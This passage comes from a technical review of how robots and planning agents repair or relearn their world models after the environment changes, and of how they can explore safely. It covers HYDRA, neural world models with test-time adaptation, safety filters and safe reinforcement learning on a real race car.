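More realistic settings also make it harder to compare prediction with outcome. Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World*, adapted HYDRA to a military simulator in which aircraft attack a radar station defended by missiles. Several aircraft act at once, in continuous time, and the simulator does not report when an action has finished, so the observed states never line up exactly with the predicted ones. Instead of comparing them step by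 step, Chao and colleagues compared only the situation at the end of each battle. They also chose by hand which numbers HYDRA could repair, and weighted the errors so that an unexpected loss of a friendly aircraft counted for more than a wrong estimate of a target's strength.

### Different repairs can fit the same evidence

Comparing only the final state with the model's prediction discards information that a diagnosis may need. In the carpet example, the robot ends up at 3.2 metres instead of 4. A loss of 0.2 metres with each command would explain this, but so would a starting position 0.8 metres further back. The robot's position after the first command distinguishes the two explanations, because it would be 0.8 metres with the loss and 0.2 metres with the wrong starting position.

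Some explanations predict the same result even at the intermediate steps. Worn wheels would shorten the robot's movements just as the carpet does, and if the model has a single number for distance per command, both explanations lead to the same repair. That repair works while the robot stays on the carpet, but on a bare floor the repaired model is right only if worn wheels were the cause.

The same problem arises with the pole. If the cart stays still, a tipping pole accelerates in proportion to gravity divided by the pole's length, so doubling both does not change how it falls. An agent that only watched could not tell the effect of gravity from the effect of length. It would have to push the cart, because a push tilts a short pole faster than a long one whatever the gravity.

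Piotrowski, Stern and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Operate in Open Worlds by Adapting Planning Models*, tested an earlier version of the method on a simpler cart that moves only left and right. Each of their two tests changed the pole's length along with either gravity or the cart's mass. They print two example repairs, but one changes only the length and the other only gravity, so neither can fully describe what had changed. The agent still returned to its best performance within about 20 episodes.

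A wrong model that predicts well is good enough for balancing a pole. It is less safe when the agent uses it in a new situation, and it weakens the claim that an engineer can learn what changed by reading the repair. More data can help. When Mohan and colleagues quadrupled the force of each push, HYDRA sometimes found a wrong repair after one episode and corrected it after later ones.

### Adding the missing precondition

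The barrier requires changing the model's structure, and researchers in classical planning have studied such repairs for longer. In their survey, Bercher and colleagues describe a repair as a change that makes the model satisfy some constraint. One common constraint is that a given plan must work. For example, if people have watched a robot fetch the box in five steps but the model rules that plan out, a program can look for a small set of changes to preconditions and effects that would allow the plan.

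Lin and Bercher proved in 2021 that deciding whether k such changes are enough is NP-complete. This means a proposed repair can be checked quickly, by running the plan through the altered model, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. A small model with five actions and 20 facts, without negative preconditions, has 300 possible changes, because each fact can be added to or removed from three lists for each action. There are about 4.5 million ways to choose three of those changes and more than a billion billion ways to choose ten.

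Sometimes the planner can't solve a problem and nobody has a plan that ought to work. The program then has to find a repair and a plan together. This task is PSPACE-complete, like classical planning itself, and is generally thought to be harder than NP-complete problems. Göbelbecker and colleagues proved this in 2010, but only for repairs to the initial state, not to the actions. Both results describe the worst case, so they don't rule out repair in practice. Lin and colleagues have since built a repair program that works as a plug-in for an ordinary code editor.

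A program can't discover the need for a badge from plans that ought to work, though. Adding a precondition never makes the model allow a plan it had ruled out, so a program given only plans that ought to work has no reason to add one. It also needs plans that the model allows but that fail in the world. Lin and colleagues added such plans to their method in 2025, motivated by plans that had failed when somebody tried them.

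A single failure is consistent with many possible repairs. Suppose the robot fails to get through D1, and its model has 20 facts that the action does not mention, such as whether the corridor lights are on or the robot is carrying a box. The action might have failed because it requires any one of these facts to have the opposite value. That makes 20 one-line repairs, before counting any that delete an effect. Like Goalie, the robot can rule out candidates as it acts, here by trying D1 again under different conditions. If it reverses half of the remaining candidate facts each time, and one of them is the real cause, five attempts are enough. But, as with Goalie, this fails if the list contains no fact about badges. Earlier successes don't help much, because the robot cannot know which of them still apply after the change.

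Most repair programs choose the candidate with the fewest changes, which keeps the repaired model close to what its designer intended. That rule can't choose among the 20 candidates here, because they all have the same length. The program could instead ask a person whether a particular fact is a precondition of a particular action, as in the work of Bryce and colleagues (2016), which Mohan and colleagues summarise. Again, the program can only ask about facts it already has.

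Large language models may help with this because their training text covers barriers and badges. Bercher and colleagues describe a method by Chen and colleagues (2024) that prompts a language model with a failed plan for reasons it might have failed, then updates the planning model accordingly. The method changes only preconditions, but it can create new objects and new kinds of fact. Caglar and colleagues (2024) use a language model to judge which repairs are plausible. A language model could therefore guess that D1 needs a badge, and would presumably rank that above "the lights must be off". A plausible guess can still be wrong, so the robot would have to find a badge and try the door.

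### Learning only the step that fails

Another approach is to leave the model incomplete and learn a way past the obstacle by trial and error. *RAPid-Learn* (Goel, Shukla and colleagues, 2022) combines a planner with reinforcement learning to do this. The agent plans as usual and checks whether each action has its expected effects. If an action fails, the agent starts learning, but only for that step. It gets a reward of 1,000 for reaching a state from which the planner can finish the job. It loses 350 if it gets past the failed step but has made the goal unreachable, for example by wasting materials, and 1 for every other move.

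The planner also guides the exploration, sometimes by taking the agent directly to an unfamiliar object. The agent favors new actions and the failed action over others. Once it learns a routine that works, it stores that routine and uses it whenever the same action fails again.

Goel and colleagues tested this in a grid world based on Minecraft, again with the task of making a pogo stick. In one of their changes, which closely resembles the barrier, the agent can no longer break a tree unless it is holding an axe, which is lying somewhere in the grid. The most reliable version of their method on this test adapted in about 2,350 steps and then succeeded 95 per cent of the time. Two learners that had practised the whole task before the change and kept training afterwards needed about 98,000 and 557,000 steps, and then succeeded 90 and 92 per cent of the time.

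In a harder test, the agent could get rubber only by standing one square away from a new kind of tree and placing a tap between them. The planner's vocabulary had no fact for standing one square away, so no combination of its existing facts could express the solution. The agent still learned the solution in about 28,500 steps, while neither of the other learners did. The method can therefore find a solution that the designer's model cannot express, which HYDRA's search cannot do.

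The environment helps the agent by supplying new actions for approaching and selecting the axe, and the agent's sensors can identify the axe. Goel and colleagues also assume that the goal stays fixed and that the planner can always produce a plan, even if the plan then fails. Their agent would miss the extra logs in PogoStick because it reacts only when an action fails.

The learned routine also stays outside the planner's model. Goel and colleagues were still working on turning such routines into actions with preconditions and effects. Until then, the robot would plan to go through D1, run into the barrier, and only then fetch the badge. The planner could not account for this detour when choosing between D1 and another door. At ten seconds a step, a real robot would also need six and a half hours for the 2,350 steps of practice.

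## Do world models learned from data recover better?

HYDRA could not repair its model at the barrier because nobody had put a badge on its list of things that might change. A neural world model doesn't need such a list. It is a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what a camera will see after an action. Further training can change any of its weights, so in principle it could learn a change that no designer had thought of. The most direct tests of this idea date from 2026, and nearly all took place in simulators.

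### Planning with a neural world model

The network has two main parts. An encoder turns the camera image oₜ into a list of numbers zₜ, often a few hundred of them. A predictor f takes zₜ and an action aₜ and estimates the list for the next image,

ẑₜ₊₁ = f(zₜ, aₜ).

Both parts learn from recorded triples of image, action and next image. Training adjusts the weights to shrink the difference between ẑₜ₊₁ and the list that the encoder computes from the real next image. The recordings need no labels or rewards. Researchers call this design a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA.

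To plan, the robot encodes its current image and a picture of the goal, which gives z_g. It then searches for the sequence of H actions that minimises

α₁‖ẑₜ₊₁ − z_g‖² + … + α_H‖ẑₜ₊H − z_g‖²,

where the weights α set how much each step counts. It carries out the first action or the first few, takes a new picture and starts again. Engineers call this loop model predictive control. It is replanning after every step with a fixed model, so it has the limits of replanning.

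A change in the world can cause errors in either the encoder or the predictor. Dimming the lights leaves the physics unchanged but may make the encoder produce the wrong numbers. Waxing the floor changes the physics, so the predictor is wrong even though the encoder is still right. In both cases the planner searches carefully for the best plan, but it relies on a model that no longer matches the world.

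### Updating the model between actions

Each new picture the robot takes shows how accurate its model's last prediction was. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) uses this feedback to retrain the model while the robot works, which is called test-time adaptation. The robot plans, executes a short sequence of commands, updates the model and plans again.

AdaJEPA stores the five most recent transitions, each made up of an image, the action taken and the next image. After every chunk, it computes the average prediction error on those five and takes a single gradient step, a small change to the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. By default it changes only the last layers of the encoder and the predictor. This adds 0.01 to 0.03 seconds to each round of planning.

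The robot on the carpet can illustrate gradient descent with a single weight, w. Its model predicts that a command moves the robot w metres. Initially w = 1, but the robot moves only 0.8 metres. The squared error is (w − 0.8)², and its slope at w = 1 is 0.4. With a learning rate of 0.25, one step lowers w by 0.1, to 0.9. The next two steps bring it to 0.85 and 0.825, approaching 0.8. HYDRA reached the same number by trying changes to quantities on its designer's list. Gradient descent needs no list, but in a real network it spreads the correction over many weights, none of which represents distance per command.

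Training an encoder on its own predictions risks collapse, in which the encoder gives every image the same list of numbers. The predictor could then be right every time, but its predictions would be useless for planning. AdaJEPA guards against this with a stop-gradient, which treats the encoding of the new image as a fixed target, so the update can only move the prediction towards it. When Wang and colleagues removed this protection, planning worked about as well, probably because one step on a few layers is too small a change to cause collapse.

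Every episode starts from the original weights. This prevents a bad update from persisting after the task and avoids forgetting, in which new training overwrites old skills. But the robot also has to adapt to the carpet again in each episode.

### Which changes it repaired

The gains were largest for new objects. In a variant of PushT, the block-pushing task, the network had trained on four shapes and had to push three others, and adaptation nearly doubled its success rate. Adaptation also compensated for a lack of training data. A model trained on 1,000 recordings of a single shape succeeded with that shape 28 per cent of the time when frozen and 61 per cent when it adapted. A frozen model trained on 16 times as many recordings succeeded 44 per cent of the time.

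In mazes with unfamiliar layouts, AdaJEPA raised a gradient-based planner's success rate from 53 to 66 per cent by changing the last layer of the predictor, and to 79 per cent by changing the first layer instead. The choice of layer mattered less for other shifts, so this difference would have been hard to predict.

Changes to the physics of a maze are a weaker test of adaptation. When Wang and colleagues cut the mass of the moving object to a fifth, or multiplied the damping by 20, the frozen model still succeeded in 76 to 82 per cent of trials. The model takes three past frames as input, and they suggest that it can infer the new physics from those without any change to its weights. The default form of adaptation raised the success rate by at most five percentage points, usually less than the variation between runs.

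Colour changes were harder to repair than blur, noise or dim lighting. Adaptation produced only modest gains when the movable block, or the fixed T that serves as a visual reference, was painted red. The network probably told the two apart by colour. Once both colours change, a few gradient steps have to train it to distinguish them another way, and it may lack the features to do so.

### Why better prediction need not mean better planning

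Suppose the model wrongly predicts that door D2 leads nowhere. The planner never chooses D2, so the robot collects transitions only at D1, and its predictions about D1 become very accurate. No observation ever contradicts the error about D2. An adaptive model learns only from the actions its planner picks, so it can predict the results of all those actions correctly and still be wrong about the one that would reach the goal.

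Mete, Kalathil and Kumar (2026), in *Adapt for Planning, Not Just Prediction*, address this by adding a second term to the quantity that each update reduces:

L = L_pred + αL_plan.

L_pred is AdaJEPA's prediction error. L_plan is the average predicted distance from the goal over the 200 action sequences that the planner evaluated last. The update changes the model but not those sequences, so it pushes the model towards predicting that they will succeed. A scaling rule keeps α small at first and lets it grow over the 30 rounds of planning. The method, called OpTTA (optimistic test-time adaptation), descends from an adaptive control method that Kumar published with A. Becker in 1982.

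Deliberately biasing a model towards optimistic predictions can be justified, despite the apparent risk of model exploitation, because the agent tests an over-optimistic plan at once. If the plan fails, it produces the transition that L_pred needs to correct the model. In the example, the robot would eventually try D2 because of this optimism.

Mete and colleagues compared the two methods against a frozen model on the same tasks. The table gives success rates when only the predictor could change. LeWM, TS and DINO-WM are pretrained world models. In Reacher, an arm has to reach a target.

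| Task, world model and shift | Frozen | AdaJEPA | OpTTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT, LeWM, corrupted images | 58.5% | 62.4% | 68.5% |
| PushT, TS, corrupted images | 47.8% | 58.3% | 74.0% |
| PushT, DINO-WM, corrupted images | 45.3% | 57.1% | 58.8% |
| Reacher, LeWM, corrupted images | 52.8% | 60.3% | 70.8% |
| TwoRoom, LeWM, corrupted images | 61.0% | 57.6% | 57.2% |
| PushT, TS, new colours | 38.1% | 40.8% | 55.2% |
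| Pushing new shapes, TS | 34.7% | 55.2% | 58.3% |
| Maze, TS, changed mass or damping | 85.6% | 87.6% | 89.2% |

OpTTA gained an average of 13.5 points over the frozen model, and AdaJEPA gained 6.9. OpTTA's error in predicting the robot's own movements was not consistently lower, so better prediction of those movements does not explain its advantage. When Mete and colleagues reversed the sign of the planning term in two of these settings, making the model slightly pessimistic, success fell below AdaJEPA's in both. The number of plans the optimism covered also mattered. OpTTA's results were worst in both settings when the optimism applied only to the plan that already looked best, and on Reacher they were worse than AdaJEPA's.

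Both methods lowered success on TwoRoom, a navigation task with two rooms. Even with clean images, success fell from 93.6 per cent to 93.2 with AdaJEPA and 91.2 with OpTTA. These losses are small, but they show that adaptation can do harm where a model already works, contrary to what Wang and colleagues concluded from their own tasks. Mete and colleagues have no explanation for the losses.

A planner can instead be pessimistic about unfamiliar plans. This suits a planner that must rely on old recordings, because nothing will correct its mistakes, whereas optimism suits one that sees the result within seconds and can try again. All of these tasks allow 30 tries at replanning, and nothing in them breaks. An optimistic model would be a poor guide where a failed attempt could do lasting harm, as it could for the man on the roof who has lost his ladder.

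### Ten failures on a real robot

A world model can learn from failures that are useless as examples to imitate. In *World Action Planner*, Zhang, Huang and Du (2026) had a real robot arm try to put a can into a basket. A vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) used images of the scene to propose where the gripper should go. In all ten attempts with a green can, the arm either hit the rim of the basket or dropped the can outside.

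Zhang and colleagues then trained a world model on those ten failures for 100 steps. Given a proposed movement, the world model generates the video that the robot's two cameras would record. The vision-language model checks this video and, if the can hits the rim, raises the target position before the robot moves.

With this check, the robot succeeded in 70 per cent of 20 trials with the green can and 60 per cent of 20 trials with a purple can that was not in the ten recordings. Without the world model, it succeeded in 10 per cent of trials with each. Two imitation-learning policies never succeeded, even after training on the same ten recorded failures, which contain no successful placement to copy.

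Ten trajectories is very few, but they were only the last stage of training. The world model started from a large pretrained video generator and had already trained on a collection of simulated robot tasks. The robot also had to learn an unfamiliar scene, which is easier in one respect than discovering that a familiar one has changed, because the researchers knew the model needed new data. The planner was slow, taking about 17 seconds to generate 20 frames and about two minutes for a complete task. In six of the 14 remaining failures, the robot still left too little clearance over the rim. In four, the can slipped from the gripper, and in the other four, the robot let go of it slightly outside the basket.

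### Reusing the last error

Retraining is not the only way to use a surprise. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) describes a method that leaves every weight alone. After the robot takes action a and observes z′, it estimates the result that another action b would have had under the same conditions as

z′ + f(z, b) − f(z, a).

The corrected estimate adds the model's predicted difference between the two actions to the observed result, which already includes the effect of whatever disturbed the robot. Suppose the robot commands 1 metre but moves 0.8 because somebody pushes against it. For a command of 3 metres, the corrected estimate is 0.8 + (3 − 1) = 2.8 metres, which is right if the person pushes the same way again.

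If carpet caused the shortfall, the estimate is wrong, because the wheels would deliver 80 per cent of any command and the robot would travel 2.4 metres. A single observation is not enough to distinguish a constant push from a proportional loss. Even unlimited ordinary recordings cannot, in general, show what a different action would have done on a given occasion, because each occasion shows the result of only one action. The method avoids this problem by assuming that the disturbance adds to the action instead of scaling it.

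Where the assumption held, the correction improved planning in five simulated environments. The planner had to find the command that would have reached a goal in the run just observed, under the same disturbance. It succeeded in 35 to 69 per cent of cases with the correction and 9 to 25 per cent without it. A planner that had the true simulator but no information about that run's disturbance succeeded in 14 to 23 per cent.

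The correction failed for a worn actuator that delivers a fraction of each command, where it made predictions worse than the uncorrected model's. It also failed where a small disturbance decided whether a pusher touched a block. Its value for later actions depended on whether the fault lasted. Over three consecutive moves with a persistent fault, success rose from 4–25 per cent to 11–51 per cent. When a fresh disturbance struck at each move, success changed by between −4 and +6 points, and with no disturbance the correction lowered success by 4 to 15 points. A robot that uses it therefore still has to distinguish a lasting change from a one-off disturbance.

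A robot can sometimes recover without learning during use. In *Back on Track*, Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a world model beforehand and used it to help a robot policy that they could not alter. A monitor estimates whether the policy is still making progress. If it isn't, a planner uses the world model to find a short corrective movement, then returns control to the policy. This raised the success rate from 72.6 to 81.5 per cent on ten simulated tasks with shifted objects and starting positions, and from 40 to 60 per cent on a real arm. But in simulation, the training data came from the same range of shifts as the test. The method handles variation that engineers expected, but adds no way to deal with a barrier put up after training.

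### World models written as code

A learned world model can be a program instead of a neural network. In *WorldCoder* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024), a language model writes the program in Python. The agent acts and records what happens, and whenever the program's predictions don't match the record, the language model rewrites the program until they do. An ordinary planner then uses the program to search for a way to reach the goal.

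A program can gain a new variable, which is what HYDRA's model needed at the barrier. WorldCoder also has its own form of optimism, because its program must both agree with the observations and imply that some plan earns the reward. A program in which door D1 never lets the robot through would fail the second requirement if there were no other way, so the language model has to propose something that might open the door. A badge is an obvious candidate, and the agent can then try it. In grid worlds and simple household tasks, WorldCoder needed less experience than deep reinforcement learning, and the agent could carry its knowledge to a related environment by editing the code.

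One long program is hard to fit to a world in which many things happen at once and some happen by chance. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, use many short programs instead, each covering one regularity, such as how a ball bounces. If program i gives the next state a probability pᵢ(s′ | s, a), the combined model is

P(s′ | s, a) ∝ p₁(s′ | s, a)^θ₁ × p₂(s′ | s, a)^θ₂ × …,

and the weights θ come from fitting the observations. A program with a weight near zero has no influence, so the system can drop it without touching the rest. Agents that planned with such models played the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge after a small number of observations, including levels they had not seen.

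Both systems receive the world as a list of objects with positions and properties. A separate encoder has to produce that list from camera images, for example by detecting a badge on the desk. This step is the hardest part of a robot's problem, and the neural models also had trouble with it.

Language-model agents can work without a separate world model, using only rules and past observations in the text they read before each decision. Adding a rule is easy, but the agent may not apply it. Zhang and colleagues instructed their planner without a world model to leave clearance when placing objects in baskets, but it still hit the rim. It apparently could not tell from the words and the picture how much clearance was enough. The planner was Gemini 3.0 Flash, but a stronger language model would not necessarily have solved the problem. On simulated tasks with rearranged objects, GPT-5.4 and Gemini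 both succeeded 38 per cent of the time without the world model.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests how well an agent can learn the rules of an unfamiliar world. It consists of small interactive games, all of which people can solve. The games come without instructions, so the player has to find out what each action does and what counts as winning.

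A high score on such games is good evidence that an agent can learn new rules by acting, but weaker evidence that it can recover when familiar rules change. A player who opens an unexplained game knows that the rules are unknown and starts by experimenting. A robot that has gone through D1 every day for a year has a model in which the door works, and must first find a reason to doubt that model. The score also doesn't show which rules the player inferred, or whether the player would notice if one of them changed.

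### Learned and hand-written models compared

Neural models need far more data before they start. AdaJEPA updates from five transitions at a time, but its networks had already trained on 16,000 recordings for the block-pushing tasks and 50,000 for the unfamiliar mazes. HYDRA's model instead needed an expert to write down the physics and mark what might change. Programs written by a language model fall in between, since they need few observations of the task but rely on the language model's training data.

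Which kind of model recovers better depends on what changed. A heavier cart changes one number in a hand-written model, and HYDRA could correct it quickly. That approach would fail on blurred images and unfamiliar shapes, because no number in the domain model represents them, while a neural model can adjust to them within a single attempt. Neither kind of system has passed the badge test. AdaJEPA could learn during one errand that driving at D1 doesn't work, but it would forget this by the next. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that adaptation may fall short when the new environment requires features missing from training. A program could represent the badge if the agent's perception detects one.

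Repairs to a neural network are also much harder to understand. An engineer can read HYDRA's new value for the cart's mass, or review a few changed lines of a Python program before the robot uses them. AdaJEPA's repair slightly changes many weights. To examine its effect, Wang and colleagues trained a decoder to turn the model's predictions back into pictures. When the robot was pushing a red block, the adapted model's pictures often showed a grey one, the colour used in training, and an unfamiliar shape could appear as a similar familiar one. The plans still improved, but an engineer looking at the pictures could have wrongly concluded that nothing in the world had changed.

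## Can a system learn about a changed world without doing damage?

Most of the learning methods described so far used simulators for training, where a failed attempt does no damage. A robot that learns in a real building can break things, including itself. This is the first objection to online learning, which means updating a model or policy from data gathered while the system is in use. To correct its model, the robot needs data from situations where the model is wrong, but in those situations it cannot reliably predict which actions cannot be undone.

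The robot can learn about many changes safely, such as the barrier at door D1, because it can always try again. But suppose room 1 also has a door D3, which the robot has never used, with an open stairwell behind it. Trying D3 once would reveal the stairwell but destroy the robot. The model includes neither the barrier nor the stairwell, so it gives the robot no reason to be more careful at D3 than at D1.

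### How many trials it takes

Learning can take many attempts even when the robot survives its failures. Suppose the robot has worked out a new routine for getting through D1, and its owner wants to be 95 per cent confident that the routine fails less than once in 100 attempts. If the failure rate were exactly 1 per cent and the attempts were independent, the chance of n successes in a row would be 0.99ⁿ. This first drops below 0.05 at n = 299, so the owner needs 299 attempts without a failure. For a failure rate below one in 1,000, the owner needs 2,995.

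A good routine can still fail this test. If its true failure rate is 0.1 per cent, it has about one chance in four of failing at least once in 299 attempts, and after one failure the owner needs 473 attempts in total. The calculation also holds only if the world stays the same throughout, so if the managers change the barrier after 200 attempts, the owner has to start the count again.

### Optimism and traps

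Some learners explore because their model assigns a high value to anything untried. In *R-max*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) gave a simple algorithm of this kind and proved that it learns efficiently. At first, R-MAX assumes that every action in every state earns the highest possible reward, R_max, and leads to an imaginary state where the robot keeps earning R_max forever. It plans with this model, acts and records the results. Once it has tried an action in a state often enough, it marks that action as known in that state and replaces the optimistic assumption with the observed reward and transition frequencies.

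If a plan made this way stays among known pairs, where the model is accurate, its reward is close to the best possible. Otherwise, it has a good chance of reaching an unknown pair, and the robot learns something. There are only finitely many pairs, so the robot cannot keep finding unknown ones forever.

The guarantee concerns average reward per step. Let N be the number of states, k the number of actions, and T the number of steps a good policy needs before its average reward is within ε of its long-run value. With probability at least 1 − δ, R-MAX comes within 2ε of the best average reward that such policies achieve. The number of steps it needs is polynomial in N, k, T, 1/ε and 1/δ, but can still be huge. The proof requires at least (4NTR_max/ε)³ tries of an action in a state before that state-action pair counts as known, where R_max is the maximum reward per step. With ten states, T =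 10, R_max = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 64 billion tries of each action in each state, although this is a worst-case figure.

Trying door D3 even once sends the robot down the stairwell and wrecks it. R-MAX rates the untried door as highly as anything in the building, so the robot soon goes through it. The guarantee still holds after the fall because Brafman and Tennenholtz define a policy's value by its result from the worst starting state. No policy earns any reward from the bottom of the stairwell, so the best achievable value is zero, and a wrecked robot achieves it. They defend the definition by arguing that an agent without prior knowledge cannot tell that an action is good until it has tried the others. They also say that their results are mainly of interest where every state can be reached from every other.

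A better algorithm cannot remove the risk of permanent failure if the agent has no information about which actions are safe. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate this with a choice between two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, but the agent doesn't know which is which. If it picks the first action with probability p, its chance of permanent failure is p if the first action is the bad one and 1 − p if the second is. Whatever the value of p, at least one of these chances is 50 per cent or more.

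*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a more general result about agents that eventually act optimally in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, though less and less often, in case something it rejected turns out to be better. The theorem states that if the agent can't find a way to earn nearly the maximum reward forever, then with probability 1 any given event either happens or permanently moves out of the agent's reach. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself.

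Such an agent can fall into a trap and still count as optimal, because optimality only requires it to do as well as possible from wherever it is. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) pointed out that the agent must explore every trap, since any of them might hide a large reward.

These results apply to agents that begin by ruling nothing out. A designer can avoid them by giving the agent some knowledge of what is safe, or someone to ask.

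### Doing only what has worked before

Recordings of successful plans are one source of such knowledge. Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, use them to build a domain model that never allows an action that might fail. For each action a, they collect every recorded state s in which somebody took it, and the state s′ that followed. The learned preconditions and effects are

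pre(a) = ⋂ s and eff(a) = ⋃ (s′ \ s).

In other words, the model requires everything that was true before every recorded success, and lists as effects only the changes that somebody observed.

Suppose an operator steers the robot through D1 three times after the barrier goes up:

| Before going through D1 | First time | Second time | Third time | Learned precondition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | in room 1, next to D1 | in room 1, next to D1 | in room 1, next to D1 | in room 1, next to D1 |
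| D1 | open | open | open | open |
| Badge | carried | carried | carried | carried |
| D2 | shut | shut | shut | shut |
| Corridor lights | on | off | on | none |
| Box | in room 2 | in room 2 | in room 1 | none |

The robot now takes a badge to D1, although it hasn't learned what the badge is for. It won't use D1 while D2 is open, because no one has demonstrated that this works. It also won't go through D3, because no recording includes that action.

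Stern and Juba prove that every plan this model allows will work. The true preconditions held before every recorded success, so they are among the learned ones, and any state that satisfies the learned preconditions satisfies the true ones. Any effect the model misses makes no difference to these plans. Suppose going through D1 switches on a lamp in room 2, but the lamp was already on in every recording. The model omits this effect but lists "the lamp is on" as a precondition, so whenever the robot goes through, the lamp is on both before and after, as predicted.

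The price is that the robot may find no plan for a task it could do. Stern and Juba show that this becomes rare with

m ≥ (2 ln d)|A|/ε × (|X| + log₂(2|A|/δ))

recordings, where |A| is the number of actions, |X| the number of state variables and d the largest number of values a variable can take. For five actions, 20 true-or-false facts and ε = δ = 0.05, this gives 3,833 recordings. With 95 per cent probability, the robot can then solve at least 95 per cent of tasks like those in the recordings. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (2021) reduces the number by learning one action for all doors, so that a recording at D2 also provides information about D1. In its worked example, 324 recordings were enough for the same two limits. But a shared action assumes that all doors work alike, apart from differences that the state describes.

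The safety proof assumes that the state is fully observed and that the world's rules don't change. If no variable represents the badge, the robot will go to D1 without a badge. Recordings from before the barrier went up are also dangerous, because they include trips without a badge, and a single such trip removes the badge from the preconditions. After a change, somebody has to recognise which recordings are out of date, discard them and make new ones, since the model has no actions without recordings.

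The robot can't relax its own rules either. Stern and Juba exclude exploration because an exploratory action might fail. Every plan the robot carries out satisfies the learned preconditions, so its own successes never remove a precondition. It will go on avoiding D1 while D2 is open until somebody else demonstrates that this is unnecessary. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) keeps track of every model that fits the demonstrations and derives a cautious model and a permissive one from them. A plan that works only in the permissive model depends on something the demonstrations have not settled, and the robot could ask for a demonstration of that.

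### Filters and shields

A less restrictive approach lets the learner propose any action, and a safety filter checks each one and modifies it only when necessary to keep the system safe. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes these filters as independent of the policy they supervise. A filter relies on an invariant set, which is a set of states that the system can always stay within by choosing suitable actions.

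For a robot rolling towards the stairwell, the set depends on its distance x from the edge, its speed v and the deceleration b that its brakes can produce. It needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so it is safe as long as

B(s) = x − v²/(2b) ≥ 0.

B is a control barrier function. The filter predicts the next state s′ and accepts the proposed action if B(s′) ≥ αB(s), where 0 ≤ α < 1. Otherwise, it substitutes the closest action that meets the condition. With α = 0, the filter intervenes only when the robot would otherwise leave the safe set. With α = 0.9, it intervenes earlier because it never lets the margin B shrink by more than a tenth in one step.

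The safe set is only as accurate as the value of b. If b is 1 metre per second squared, a robot moving at 1 metre per second can stop within half a metre, and a filter with α = 0 brakes at about that distance from the edge. If waxing the floor lowers the true value to 0.25, the robot needs two metres to stop. It goes over the edge at about 0.87 metres per second, although the filter accepted only actions that it calculated to be safe. An engineer could instead assume a braking value of 0.2. The robot would then stop in time on either floor, but at 1 metre per second it would have to start braking two and a half metres from the edge.

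Other methods for finding safe actions include reachability analysis, predictive filters and shields. Reachability analysis works out the whole set of safe states in advance, while predictive filters plan a short safe trajectory each time. Shields are used with discrete models, such as the one with rooms and doors. A program starts with the forbidden states, adds every state from which the robot cannot be sure of avoiding them, and repeats this until there are none left to add. The shield then blocks any action that might lead into the resulting set. But the shield relies on the model, so if the model doesn't show a stairwell behind D3, the shield lets the robot through.

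All these methods therefore need a world model, but it can be much smaller than the planner's. A filter that keeps the robot away from edges has to model braking and edges but not badges, so the robot can experiment safely at D1 even if the planner's model of D1 is wrong. Engineers can also test a small model more thoroughly. But building a valid barrier function for a complicated machine is hard, as *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) acknowledges.

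Filters also slow learning. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an existing safety layer hampered exploration, particularly early in training. Its method alters an action only when the robot is moving toward a limit, not away from it.

If the system has to learn where the dangers are, errors in what it learns can make it violate safety limits. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) describes robots that learned the safety costs of unfamiliar surroundings as they moved. They violated the limits much less often than the baselines did, and the remaining violations came mainly from poor settings in the learned cost model. Data can also enlarge the safe zone. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes a method in which a better model makes more states provably safe, and exploring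 those states improves the model further. The method guarantees that the safe zone never shrinks. This guarantee would be a fault in a changed world, because waxing the floor makes some previously safe states dangerous.

### Learning on a real car

Two experiments from 2026 tested whether a machine can learn on real hardware without breaking its safety limits. Both used a small remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands a second and had to reach a goal behind tyres without hitting them. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), Wendl, As and colleagues gave the car a cautious policy trained in a simulator. While the car tried out a new policy, their program, SOOPER, added the safety penalty so far to a pessimistic estimate of the penalty still to come if the cautious policy took over after the proposed action. If the total reached a fixed limit, the cautious policy took over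 at once. With a limit of 10 and a penalty so far of 3, the new policy could continue if the estimate was 5, but the cautious policy would take over if it was 8.

The new policy also trained in a learned world model. Each simulated drive ended wherever the cautious policy would have had to take over, so the new policy learned to find good routes that didn't trigger a takeover. Across five runs, it earned roughly twice the cautious policy's reward, and Wendl and colleagues report no violation of the cost limit during learning.

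In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) began with recorded drives of the real car. Their method keeps several models that are plausible given the data and allows only policies that stay within the cost limit in every model. They repeated the experiment three times and report that the car stayed within the limit throughout while its reward improved. A version that used only the average of its cost estimates had higher costs. A similar version, which applied the limit only to the average model, exceeded the limit in both simulated tasks, pole-balancing and pendulum.

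The car could have had collisions without any violations, because both methods limit the expected total cost of a drive, and an occasional bump can be within that limit. Vignola and colleagues measured cost as the kinetic energy that the car lost in collisions, and neither paper gives a count of collisions on the real car. The number of repetitions is also small. If we count each repetition as one trial, five clean trials rule out a violation rate above 45 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, and three rule out a rate above 63 per cent. Each repetition contained many drives, so the evidence about a single drive is stronger, but still weaker than an owner would want for a machine working near people.

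The proofs behind the two methods require prior knowledge. Wendl and colleagues assume that they have a policy that is safe in every model they initially consider plausible, and that one of those models describes the true world. Vignola and colleagues state that nobody can certify a policy as safe without some assumption about the unknown dynamics. Their proof is for a different kind of model from the neural networks they used on the car.

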